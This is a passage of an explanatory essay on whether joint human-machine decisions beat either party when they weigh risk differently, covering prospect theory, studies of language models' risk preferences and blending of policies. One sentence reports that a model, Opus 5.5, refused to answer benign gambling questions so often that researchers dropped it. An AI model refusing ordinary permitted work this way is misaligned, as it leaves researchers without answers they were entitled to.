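# When people and machines weigh risk differently: whether their joint decisions beat either alone

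## The two parties, their objectives and the test of a joint policy

In a joint human-machine decision, a person and a statistical model both contribute to the choice in a single case. Judges setting bail often have a computed risk score, loan officers have a credit score, and doctors have a growing number of diagnostic models. The person and the model can have different objectives even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a doctor and a model both put a patient's chance of a dangerous infection at 5 per cent. An untreated infection causes 100 units of harm. Treatment prevents that harm but causes 6 units through side effects, whether or not the patient has the infection. Leaving the patient untreated therefore causes 5 units of harm on average, compared with 6 for treatment, so a model built to minimise average harm will recommend sending the patient home. The doctor chooses to treat because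 one in twenty such patients would come back gravely ill.

A hospital may make better decisions by combining a doctor's judgment with a model's than by relying on either alone. To find out, it first has to decide what "better" means and for whom.

### Policies, losses and the overall objective

A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each case. The model's policy in the example is to treat every patient whose risk of infection exceeds 6 per cent. The doctor's policy has a lower threshold. The loss is the harm that a decision turns out to cause in a particular case, and the expected risk of a policy is its average loss, with each outcome counted at its actual probability:

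R(π) = E[ℓ(π(X), Y)]

Here π is the policy, X the available facts about the case, Y the true outcome and ℓ the loss. Nobody can observe the true average loss, so developers minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a set of past cases. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) calls this the typical way to train a model, but objects that it leaves out how the person will use the recommendation.

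A joint policy takes the person's decision and the machine's decision and produces one decision per case. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, proposed scoring all three policies with a single evaluation function, F. This is the overall objective, and it may differ both from what the person is trying to achieve and from what the machine minimises. The joint policy shows complementarity if

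F(joint) > max{F(human), F(machine)}.

When F counts losses, the joint policy's F must be lower than either party's alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition this way. Both papers use a strict inequality, so a joint policy that only ties with the better party fails.

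F must be the same on both sides, because changing it can change which policy is better. Suppose the hospital scores the 5 per cent patient by average harm. The harm is 5 if the patient is sent home and 6 if treated, so the model has the better policy. Now suppose the hospital uses the doctor's weighting, which counts a 5 per cent chance of disaster as if it were about 11 per cent (the next part explains where that number comes from). The harm of sending the patient home rises to 11 while that of treating stays at 6, so the doctor has the better policy. A comparison is worthless if it scores the doctor by one measure and the model by the other, or if F is chosen after the results are known.

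Requiring a joint policy to beat both parties is also stricter than the test many researchers use. Hemmer and colleagues point out that studies often show a human-AI team outperforming unaided people without comparing the team to the model alone. A hospital that already owns the model needs that comparison as much as the one with unaided people.

A pair can pass this test and still perform poorly. Ferrario and colleagues note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate model pass if they do less badly together than either does alone, and that passing does not show how large the gain was or how many hours of work it took. The test also requires the true outcomes, so it can be used to evaluate past decisions but not to decide whether a doctor should trust the model or their own judgement about a current patient. If neither party was aiming at F, a single decision-maker optimised directly for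 F might do better than the pair, so the pair should be compared with that benchmark as well as with each party alone.

### How people weight probabilities

The standard account of the doctor's behaviour is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory a person multiplies the value of an outcome by a decision weight w(p) in place of its probability p. Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

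w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values produce an inverted S, which gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Their median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains. They fitted the same formula separately for losses and got 0.69, a slightly straighter curve.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another form from axioms about choice:

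w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

Prelec's curve has the same general shape. It always crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, about 0.37, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. The table compares the curves, using α = 0.65 for illustration.

| Actual probability | Tversky-Kahneman, gains (γ = 0.61) | Tversky-Kahneman, losses (γ = 0.69) | Prelec (α = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
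| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The doctor's problem involves only losses, so the middle curve applies. A 5 per cent chance of losing 100 weighs as much as a certain loss of 11, well above the loss of 6 from treatment. A doctor with these weights treats once w(p) passes 0.06, at a risk of about 2 per cent. The two parties therefore agree on every patient above 6 per cent and every patient below 2 per cent, and disagree only in between. The exact lower limit is unreliable because it falls outside the range of 0.05 to 0.95 in which Tversky and Kahneman found the formula reasonable. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

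The disagreement reverses when the mild treatment is replaced by an operation with a certain loss of 80 units. The model recommends operating once the risk passes 80 per cent, while the doctor holds off until about 92 per cent. The person in this theory is therefore not always the more cautious party, since the doctor here gambles on the patient being well to avoid a large, certain loss.

The theory gives extra weight to extreme outcomes and less weight to those in between, so rarity alone does not give an outcome extra weight. It is called "cumulative" because a person first ranks the outcomes. The weight of a loss is then w(the chance of something at least this bad) minus w(the chance of something worse). A 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 0.11, while a 5 per cent chance of a middling outcome, with a 30 per cent chance of something worse, gets only 0.03.

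Prospect theory also describes how people value outcomes. They judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually the situation they regard as normal, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, again using median estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 · x^0.88. Most people in their experiment would accept a coin flip only if the possible gain was about twice the possible loss. The same event can be a gain or a loss depending on the reference point. A loan officer who expected no defaults this quarter sees one default as a loss, while a colleague who had budgeted for three may see it as a gain.

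For the patient with the infection, loss aversion changes nothing, because every outcome is a loss and the factor of 2.25 cancels. But the exponent raises the doctor's threshold from about 2 per cent to about 3, because it shrinks the loss of 100 proportionally more than the loss of 6.

These figures come from 25 graduate students choosing among gambles of at most $400, so they are weak evidence about doctors or judges. Even so, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, still list 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69 as typical values when they pit simulated people with prospect-theory preferences against AI agents that maximise expected utility.

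To compare whole policies, researchers need to carry the weighting over from single gambles to a set of cases. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, did this by defining what they call human risk:

R_H = E[ℓ · w′(G(ℓ))]

G(ℓ) is the share of cases with a loss no greater than ℓ, and w′ is the slope of the weighting curve. The curve is steepest at its ends, so the cases with the smallest and largest losses get more weight than those in between. If w(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere and human risk equals expected risk.

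Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between expected risk and human risk with two models. The first has no loss 95 per cent of the time and loses 100 the other 5 per cent, while the second loses 5.01 every time. Expected risk is lower for the first model by 0.01, but human risk is much lower for the second. Human risk also depends on more than the mean and variance of the losses. Liu and colleagues construct a family of models whose losses all have the same mean and variance, so their expected risk is the same, but human risk is higher for those whose losses are concentrated in a few bad cases.

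### Objective, target, information and skill

A doctor who treats a patient whom the model would send home may have a different objective from the model's. Several other explanations also fit, and they have very different consequences for combining the doctor's judgment with the model's. Rastogi and colleagues list twelve ways human and machine decision-making can differ, from the actions available to the time each takes. Four kinds of difference matter most for what a joint gain means.

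Parties with different objectives would choose differently even with the same facts, because they score outcomes or probabilities differently. Probability weighting is one source of this difference. Rastogi and colleagues also mention bankers, who may care about keeping a client or following their organisation's lending practices as well as about the risk of default.

The two parties' targets differ when the machine predicts something other than what everyone wants to know. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a hospital tool used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care, which contributed to worse decisions about care for black patients than for white ones. A doctor and the designers of such a tool could fully agree that care should go to the sickest and still disagree about many patients, because cost is a poor measure of sickness.

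The doctor and the model may also have different information. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and much of that never reaches the model as data. If the patient's appearance raises the doctor's estimate from 5 per cent to 8, treating is the right choice even by average harm, and the doctor needs no special attitude to risk to choose it. The remaining difference is skill, which is how well each uses the same information. People are worse than machines at noticing small numerical differences, and may give different answers to the same case on different days, but they are often better at coping with a case unlike any in the training data.

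Only the difference in objective bears on whether it helps to have two parties who weigh risk differently. If a joint policy improves because the doctor saw something, a doctor who minimised average harm would have improved it just as much, and the hospital could perhaps get the same improvement more cheaply by recording what the doctor saw. The same applies if the improvement comes from correcting for a bad proxy, where the obvious remedy is a better proxy.

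Researchers seldom separate differences in what the parties know from differences in what they want. Outside the laboratory, they can usually observe the decision and the outcome but have to guess what the person knew or cared about. Experimenters have more control, but many leave objectives out of their studies. Hemmer and colleagues name two key sources of complementarity, asymmetry of information and asymmetry of capability. Their framework leaves out differing objectives because it assumes that every case has a correct answer and uses one loss function to measure the distance from it. In one of their experiments, people valued houses with a model's help and also saw a photograph that the model lacked. Any gain traceable to the photograph is a gain from information, whatever the participants' attitudes to risk.

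Rastogi and colleagues complain that studies of real settings often report a team gain without explaining it. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats their advice to identify the concrete source of a gain before expecting one.

Probability weighting could be part of a person's objective or a failure of skill. A doctor who believes that a 5 per cent risk is really 11 per cent has made a mistake, while one who knows that it is 5 per cent but gives catastrophe extra weight has a different objective, yet both make the same choices. Rastogi and colleagues class the weighting as part of the objective, but describe it in terms of how people "perceive" probabilities. The original experiment favours treating it as an objective, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants were shown the probabilities on a screen, so the weights reflect how they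 used numbers they knew. A doctor at the bedside has to estimate the probability, which makes it hard to tell a different objective from a mistake. The choice of the yardstick F depends on which it is, because a hospital might well want F to give extra weight to deaths but would hardly want it to reproduce an arithmetical error.

### Routing and blending

Once two policies exist, there are many ways to make one out of them. Rastogi and colleagues cover a large family with a weighted average. For case i,

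joint decision = hᵢ × human decision + (1 − hᵢ) × machine decision,

where hᵢ is the person's share, between 0 and 1. If every hᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, each case goes wholly to one party. This is routing, also called deferral. If the shares lie strictly between 0 and 1, the result is blending, and both parties have a hand in each case.

Suppose the doctor and the model each propose a drug dose, in milligrams, for four patients, and we later learn the right dose for each. F is the average error, so a lower F is better.

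| Patient | Right dose | Doctor | Model | Best routing | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 52 | 36 | 36 | 44 |
| Average error | | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Both joint policies pass the test, but for different reasons. Routing helps with patients A and B, where one party is exactly right. It can't help with patient C, because both proposals are off by 6 milligrams. Blending gives patient C exactly the right dose because one proposal is too high and the other is too low by the same amount. If both had been too high, no average of the two could have been as low as 30 milligrams.

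The best routing in the table also requires knowing the right dose when choosing whom to follow, which no hospital does. With that knowledge, giving the doctor shares of 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.25 would do even better, bringing the error to zero for all four patients. Shares chosen this way are oracle weights, and they set an upper limit on what a joint policy could achieve. A router that chose the wrong party for patients A, B and D would average an error of 7, worse than either party alone. The equal blend doesn't require knowing the right dose. Its average error can never exceed the midpoint between the doctor's and the model's average errors, which is 4.75 here, but that doesn't guarantee an error below the model's 4.

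Rastogi and colleagues use two numbers to describe how a joint policy divides the work. Across-case complementarity is the variance of the shares hᵢ. Within-case complementarity is 1 minus the average squared difference between the two parties' shares. If a policy gives two patients to the doctor and two to the model, the across-case figure is 0.25, its maximum, and the within-case figure is 0. If the doctor's share is 0.3 in every case, the within-case figure is 0.84 and the across-case figure is 0, because the share doesn't vary. The paper prints 0.84 for both, apparently by mistake. Neither number measures complementarity in the sense of the test. For example, the router that got its patients backwards would score well above zero on the across-case measure.

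Many decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant or treat a patient, allow only a yes or a no. The parties can still blend the inputs to the decision, such as their risk scores or thresholds. A threshold halfway between the doctor's, about 2 per cent, and the model's, 6 per cent, would be 4 per cent. The patient at 5 per cent would then get treatment, and a patient at 3 per cent would go home.

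Conversation between the parties can also produce a new answer rather than an average of their first two. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a model that finds no cancer. After comparing the region of the scan behind the model's result with the patient's history, they conclude that the tumour is benign. In a companion example with 25 cases, the model alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. A perfect router, which would choose the correct answer whenever either party had it, would still get those 5 wrong. The imagined team resolves 3 of them through discussion and corrects 3 more of the model's errors by adopting the person's answer. It also gets 2 cases wrong that the model had right. Its total of 9 errors is lower than either party's alone, so it passes the test, but higher than the router's 5.

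## How people and AI models evaluate risk when tested

In the infection example, the model minimises average harm while the doctor gives a rare disaster extra weight. Only some machines behave like this model, and whether people give rare disasters extra weight depends partly on how they learned about the risk.

Developers build a bail or credit score by fitting a model to past cases to minimise an average loss. They choose the model's attitude to risk when they define that loss, so researchers don't need an experiment to discover it. Many of these models output only a probability, and the hospital or court then sets the attitude to risk by choosing a threshold. Developers could also train on the human risk that Liu and colleagues defined, but they would have to do so deliberately.

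Language models such as GPT and Claude first learn to predict text that people have written. Developers then adjust them, usually with people's ratings of their answers and often with practice on mathematical problems. Neither step specifies how much a 5 per cent chance of disaster should count, so researchers have to find out a model's attitude to risk by offering it gambles, as psychologists do with people.

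### Twenty language models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They started from three pairs of options and varied the presentation. They either stated the probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also swapped the order of the options, turned gains into losses, and asked the models to answer with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. Each model answered each version ten times.

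For every version, Ge and colleagues calculated how often a model or the group of people picked a given option. They correlated those rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall exactly in step with that agent's choices.

The leading models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff agent. They included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations with that agent below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. The conversational models did not imitate people well either, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

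Ge and colleagues think the figure of 0.14 probably reflects their choice of gambles, which bring out human departures from expected value. It does not mean that people generally ignore expected value, and three different pairs of gambles could have given a much higher number. The contrast between the two groups of models is more secure, since all the models faced the same gambles and the split held when the researchers resampled the answers. The split also appeared between models of similar size from the same family. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics chose much more like the expected-payoff agent than the version trained for conversation did.

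Ge and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter form of prospect theory to the choices. One parameter, γ, measures probability weighting, and 1 again means no distortion. Two others measure decisiveness, which is how reliably the chooser takes the option with the higher value under the fitted theory. A chooser with decisiveness near zero picks between the options almost at random.

| | γ, probabilities stated | γ, past payoffs shown | Decisiveness for gains, stated | Decisiveness for losses, stated |
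|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 96 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 832 | 711 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 221 | 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 205 | 0.01 |

With stated probabilities, people and reasoning models have almost identical values of γ, so this fit suggests that they don't differ mainly in how they weight probabilities. They differ more in that people chose between losses nearly at random. However, when Ge and colleagues fitted another version of the theory to the same choices, the human γ fell to 0.13, an extreme distortion. Three pairs of gambles are too few to settle which fit is right. They are also too few to show that GPT-5.1 distorts probabilities, because a mild distortion changes a choice only when the two options are close in value. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models act on expected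 payoff where people often don't, but weak evidence that probability weighting is the reason.

### Why tests of language models disagree

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, for stakes of up to £12. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 per cent when it had the lower. Estimates of loss aversion across the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people.

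Yet prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than expected value did. Part of the reason is that most models took the sure amount when the two options had the same expected value, which a rule based only on expected value cannot explain. Choosing the sure amount in a tie does not lower the average payoff, so the better fit is compatible with choices close to those of an expected-value maximiser. Every gamble had even odds, so the result does not show how the models treat rare events.

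*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports more caution. Twelve models chose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. One might offer 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. An expected-value maximiser always takes the higher expected return. All twelve models were risk-averse, by amounts that varied with the company that made them. The strength of a model's preference could also change when Buchanan and Foster reordered the options or added a third option plainly worse than one of the others.

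The two results are less contradictory than they look. Buchanan and Foster presented the choice as an investment and made the models answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so the models could not reason before answering. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that both conditions affect how models treat risk. The older GPT models it tested were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason first. Among thirteen realistic scenarios, a pension fund's choice of investment was the one that made even GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly risk-averse.

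Mikaelson and colleagues, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested the most recent models in any of these studies. Their main measure was the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds as good as a gamble. A risk-neutral chooser offered a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, should switch to the sure option at about 10 tokens. The sure offers rose in whole tokens, so a chooser who preferred the gamble to 9 tokens but not to 10 would score about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

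Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether newer models choose differently because they are better at arithmetic. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and had two other models classify the reasoning in their replies. Most of the older models calculated the expected value correctly even when they chose against it because of details in the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

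Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, with strong risk aversion in six of the thirteen scenarios. In the pension case, it calculated that the riskier fund had the higher expected return but chose the safer one, explaining that the pension fund's purpose was to meet its obligations to retired teachers. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that this explanation may not reflect how the model chose. If it does, Opus 5 had a different objective and had not made a mistake. It was also more cautious on a person's behalf than on its own. Its certainty equivalent for the same kind of gamble was 7.98 when a person would receive the tokens and 9.10 when it would receive them. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

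In a test with dollar stakes, all four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes grew, while two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble's expected value was $10. At $10 million, it would accept a sure payment about 8 per cent below the expected value to avoid the gamble. The reduction was about 15 per cent for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. A bank that tested one of these four models on small loans could misjudge how cautious the model would be with large ones.

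The trend towards neutrality differs from an earlier finding. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked older models classic questions from psychology and found that larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, while Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability after new evidence, more advanced models gave less human-like and more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

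The models' age probably explains much of the conflict, since Bini and colleagues tested the GPT-4 generation. The questions may also matter, because several come from Kahneman and Tversky's most famous experiments, and a large model could have been trained on both the questions and the usual human answers. Ge and colleagues altered their gambles to make this less likely.

These results provide little evidence about how a recent model would treat the patient with a 5 per cent risk. Mikaelson and colleagues, like Marks and Vollberg, used only even odds. Tversky and Kahneman's curves change a probability of 50 per cent by no more than about a sixth, but they more than double one of 5 per cent. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes still need testing.

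Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, did vary the probabilities, although with an older model, Qwen 2.5-32B. They fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula and got a weighting parameter of 1.001 for gains, which is almost no distortion, but 0.80 for losses. At 0.80, a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 weighs as much as a certain loss of about 8.6. Treatment costs 6, so this model would make the same choice as the doctor. But when the researchers gave it the identity of a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, its loss aversion fell from 1.54 to 0.80 in both cases, so it went from weighing losses more heavily than gains to weighing them less heavily.

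### Changing a model's attitude to risk

A user can sometimes change a language model's attitude to risk by adding a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, and the models' answers became only slightly more rational. Adding further useful information to that instruction did not work. Buchanan and Foster had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They chose several levels of risk tolerance in advance, and the fine-tuned model's choices closely matched them. An organisation that can retrain a language model can therefore choose the model's attitude to risk, much as developers choose a loss function for a conventional model.

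A model's attitude to risk can also change by accident. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 one of three scientific papers on loss aversion in people and then offered them gambles on a coin toss. The papers put average human loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported more of it, even when the text described it as a bias. The instructions told the models to answer using only the text provided, so some of this copying came from following instructions. But people often give such instructions when they want a model to rely on a particular set of documents.

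### Risks that people read about and risks they have lived with

Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who read the probabilities, tended to give rare events too much weight. People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to give rare events too little. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*). A doctor who reads "5 per cent" on a screen may give the risk too much weight, while one who relies on memories of similar patients may give it too little.

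Some of the gap may come from a difference in information. If the true risk of grave illness is 5 per cent, a doctor who has seen 20 such patients has a 36 per cent chance of having seen none become gravely ill. After 100 patients, that chance is below 1 per cent. A doctor who has never seen a grave case and sends the next patient home may have the same objective as the model but less data.

The effect of experience also changes direction over time. Horowitz and Plonsky describe a "wavy" response to rare events in experiments where people make the same choice repeatedly. Just after a rare event, people act as if it had become less likely, and this effect is strongest about three rounds later. Their sensitivity to such events then rises, peaking 12 to 15 rounds after the event before fading. If doctors behave this way, their treatment threshold would depend on how recently they saw a disaster.

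Ge and colleagues showed lists of past payoffs, a mild version of learning from experience because participants read all the outcomes at once and did not have to choose repeatedly. People's γ rose from 0.79 to 0.92, so they overweighted small probabilities less but did not underweight them. Their choices moved closer to those of the expected-payoff agent. All the leading language models moved away from that agent, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 by a small amount and the conversational models by a large one. With lists of payoffs, people and reasoning models weighted probabilities in much the same way.

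In a joint decision, the person often knows about a risk from both experience and description. A doctor may have years of experience with an infection before seeing the model's estimate of 5 per cent, which turns a risk known from experience into one described by a number.

### Whether probability weighting is a preference or a mistake

Even when people clearly overweight a stated probability, economists disagree about whether the weights are part of the person's objective or result from a lack of skill. The answer affects whether the overall objective, F, should include the weights.

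Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the effects of risk and complexity by taking the risk out of gambles. In one task, participants put a dollar value on a set of 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A cautious person has good reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but any other value for the mirror is a mistake because its payment involves no risk.

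The 184 participants in the main experiment treated lotteries and mirrors almost alike. With lotteries, they showed the usual pattern of giving too much weight to small chances of winning or losing and too little to large ones. The pattern was 97 per cent as strong with mirrors, which had no probabilities to weight, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value with lotteries (a correlation of 0.68). If the pattern were purely an attitude to risk, participants should have shown it with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14 per cent did.

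Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference is a mistake people make because lotteries are complex. Oprea suggests that people fall back on rough rules to avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly. The mistakes do not seem to come from difficult sums, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the results to confusing instructions. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on the questions that checked whether they understood the task. As a group, these participants valued plainly worse options above better ones at 5 to 10 times the rate in previous studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this reading, people who understand the task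 still weight probabilities, and do so because of the risk.

Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated the confusion and that their result depended on using medians. If 60 of 100 careful participants value a mirror correctly and 40 undervalue it, the median error is zero but the average error is not. Oprea reported that errors among the careful quarter still leaned clearly in the direction of prospect theory. In *"Complexity" 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defended the use of medians. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the median describes a typical careful participant, while the average also reflects a minority who make large errors.

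Another of Oprea's experiments, with 113 university students, produced results between the two positions. The students had more training in the task than participants in the main experiment and could earn five times as much. Their probability weighting was weaker with both lotteries and mirrors. It was 82 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong. By simple subtraction, attitudes to risk could account for about a fifth of these students' probability weighting and nearly half of their loss aversion. The share for probability weighting was close to zero in Oprea's main sample and close to 100 per cent among the typical careful participants in the critics' analysis, so a single figure for "people" is hard to defend. It also isn't obvious which group doctors and judges resemble, because they are trained and have much at stake but often have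 little time.

A third explanation is that the brain registers probabilities imprecisely and then compensates for the imprecision. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain first turns a probability p into a noisy signal, m = F(p) + noise, where F is an encoding function unrelated to the overall objective. It then estimates p by averaging all the probabilities that could have produced the signal, giving more weight to those that are common in its experience.

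This produces the inverted S if the brain tells probabilities apart more finely near 0 and 1 than in the middle. A signal that suggests 5 per cent then fits a wider range of probabilities above 5 per cent than below it, because the higher ones are harder to tell apart. The brain's estimate is the average of the probabilities that fit, so it is above 5 per cent. Near 95 per cent the reverse happens, and the estimate is too low.

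Tong and colleagues tested the theory on earlier experiments in which 86 people estimated the percentage of dots that were a certain colour. Although the task involved no risk, people overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones. When the researchers used the data to estimate where the brain is most precise, they found the predicted peaks near 0 and 1, and they found the same shape in people's choices between lotteries. People may therefore distort a probability even when it is stated on a screen, which weakens the case for interpreting Tversky and Kahneman's weights as a pure preference.

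On this account, the distortion comes from averaging over the candidate probabilities, which gives the smallest expected squared error that a noisy signal allows, rather than from preference or carelessness. The distortion should also change with the probabilities a person is used to. In a new experiment with dots, Tong and colleagues showed people percentages that clustered around two values, and people's estimates shifted to reflect those clusters. A doctor who mostly sees patients with very low risks might therefore weight a 5 per cent risk differently from a colleague in intensive care, even if both want the same thing for the patient.

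## When different objectives alone make a joint decision better

Suppose the doctor and the model have the same facts, estimate the same probabilities, and each choose the policy that is best by their own measure. Any gain from combining them must then come from the difference in their objectives. Let F_M be the machine's measure and F_H the person's, both counting losses, so that lower is better. Rastogi and colleagues proposed an overall objective that mixes the two:

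F = θF_M + (1 − θ)F_H

The organisation gives the machine's measure a weight θ between 0 and 1. Suppose F_M is average harm and F_H is the doctor's weighted version of it. A hospital with θ = 1 considers only average harm, while one with θ = 0 gives rare disasters as much extra weight as the doctor does.

### Why a compromise scores better than either party

Suppose the decision is a drug dose of x milligrams, with F_M = (x − 2)², F_H = (x − 6)² and θ = 1/2. The machine chooses 2 and the person chooses 6.

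| Dose | F_M | F_H | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (machine's choice) | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 (joint choice) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 (person's choice) | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The joint dose halves the overall loss, so it shows complementarity. Yet each party is worse off by its own measure than if it had decided alone, with a loss of 4 instead of 0. Both could still prefer the compromise to tossing a coin for control, which would give each an expected loss of 8, the average of 0 and 16.

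The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A strictly convex F curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, so only one policy has the lowest F. If neither party's policy is that one, an organisation that is free to choose any joint policy can choose it and beat both. Without strict convexity, a party's policy could differ from the best one and still tie with it.

If F_M and F_H are both strictly convex and smooth, some blend of the two policies will also beat both. The machine's policy minimises F_M, which is almost flat near its minimum, so a small move towards the person's policy raises F_M very little. The same move lowers F_H much more, because F_H is steep there. For example, raising the dose from 2 to 2.1 milligrams adds 0.01 to F_M and takes 0.79 off F_H. The organisation can therefore start with the policy of whichever party scores better on F and move it slightly towards the other's.

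How much the organisation gains depends heavily on θ. In the dose example, the best joint dose beats the better party by 4 when θ is 0.5, but by only 0.16 when θ is 0.9. The organisation also has to know θ to find the right blend. At θ = 0.9, the best dose is 2.4 milligrams, and any dose above 2.8 is worse than the machine's own. An even split would score 4, which is worse than the machine's 1.6.

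*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies similar reasoning to groups of AI models. Its experiment had language models answer as different personas. On every dataset, the best weighted mix of their answers matched people's judgements substantially better than any single persona did. Only the size of the improvement is informative, because the best mix can always do at least as well as its best member by giving that member all the weight. Finding the best mix also required the human judgements, much as finding the right dose requires θ.

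The gain in the dose example follows from how F is defined. Once an organisation counts both measures, neither party's policy is likely to be the best, and a compromise will beat both. As expected, Rastogi and colleagues found such gains when they simulated a mixed objective.

### A yes-or-no decision

A yes-or-no treatment decision does not allow an intermediate dose. Suppose patients' risks of illness, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with a loss of 1, and failing to treat a sick one is a miss, with a loss of 4. For a patient with risk p, the average loss is therefore 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the best policy is to treat every patient whose risk is above 0.2.

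A policy with threshold t misses some of the patients below t and raises some false alarms above it. Its average loss is

2t² + (1 − t)²/2 = 0.4 + 2.5(t − 0.2)².

Suppose the person sets the treatment threshold at 0.1 and the machine sets it at 0.3. Each threshold is 0.1 away from the best one, so each party loses 0.425 on average. They choose different thresholds because they value a miss differently. A threshold of 0.1 is right if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.3 is right if it is 2.33 times as bad. The hospital's figure of 4 is a mixture of the two with θ = 0.75.

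| Threshold | Loss by machine's measure | Loss by person's measure | F |
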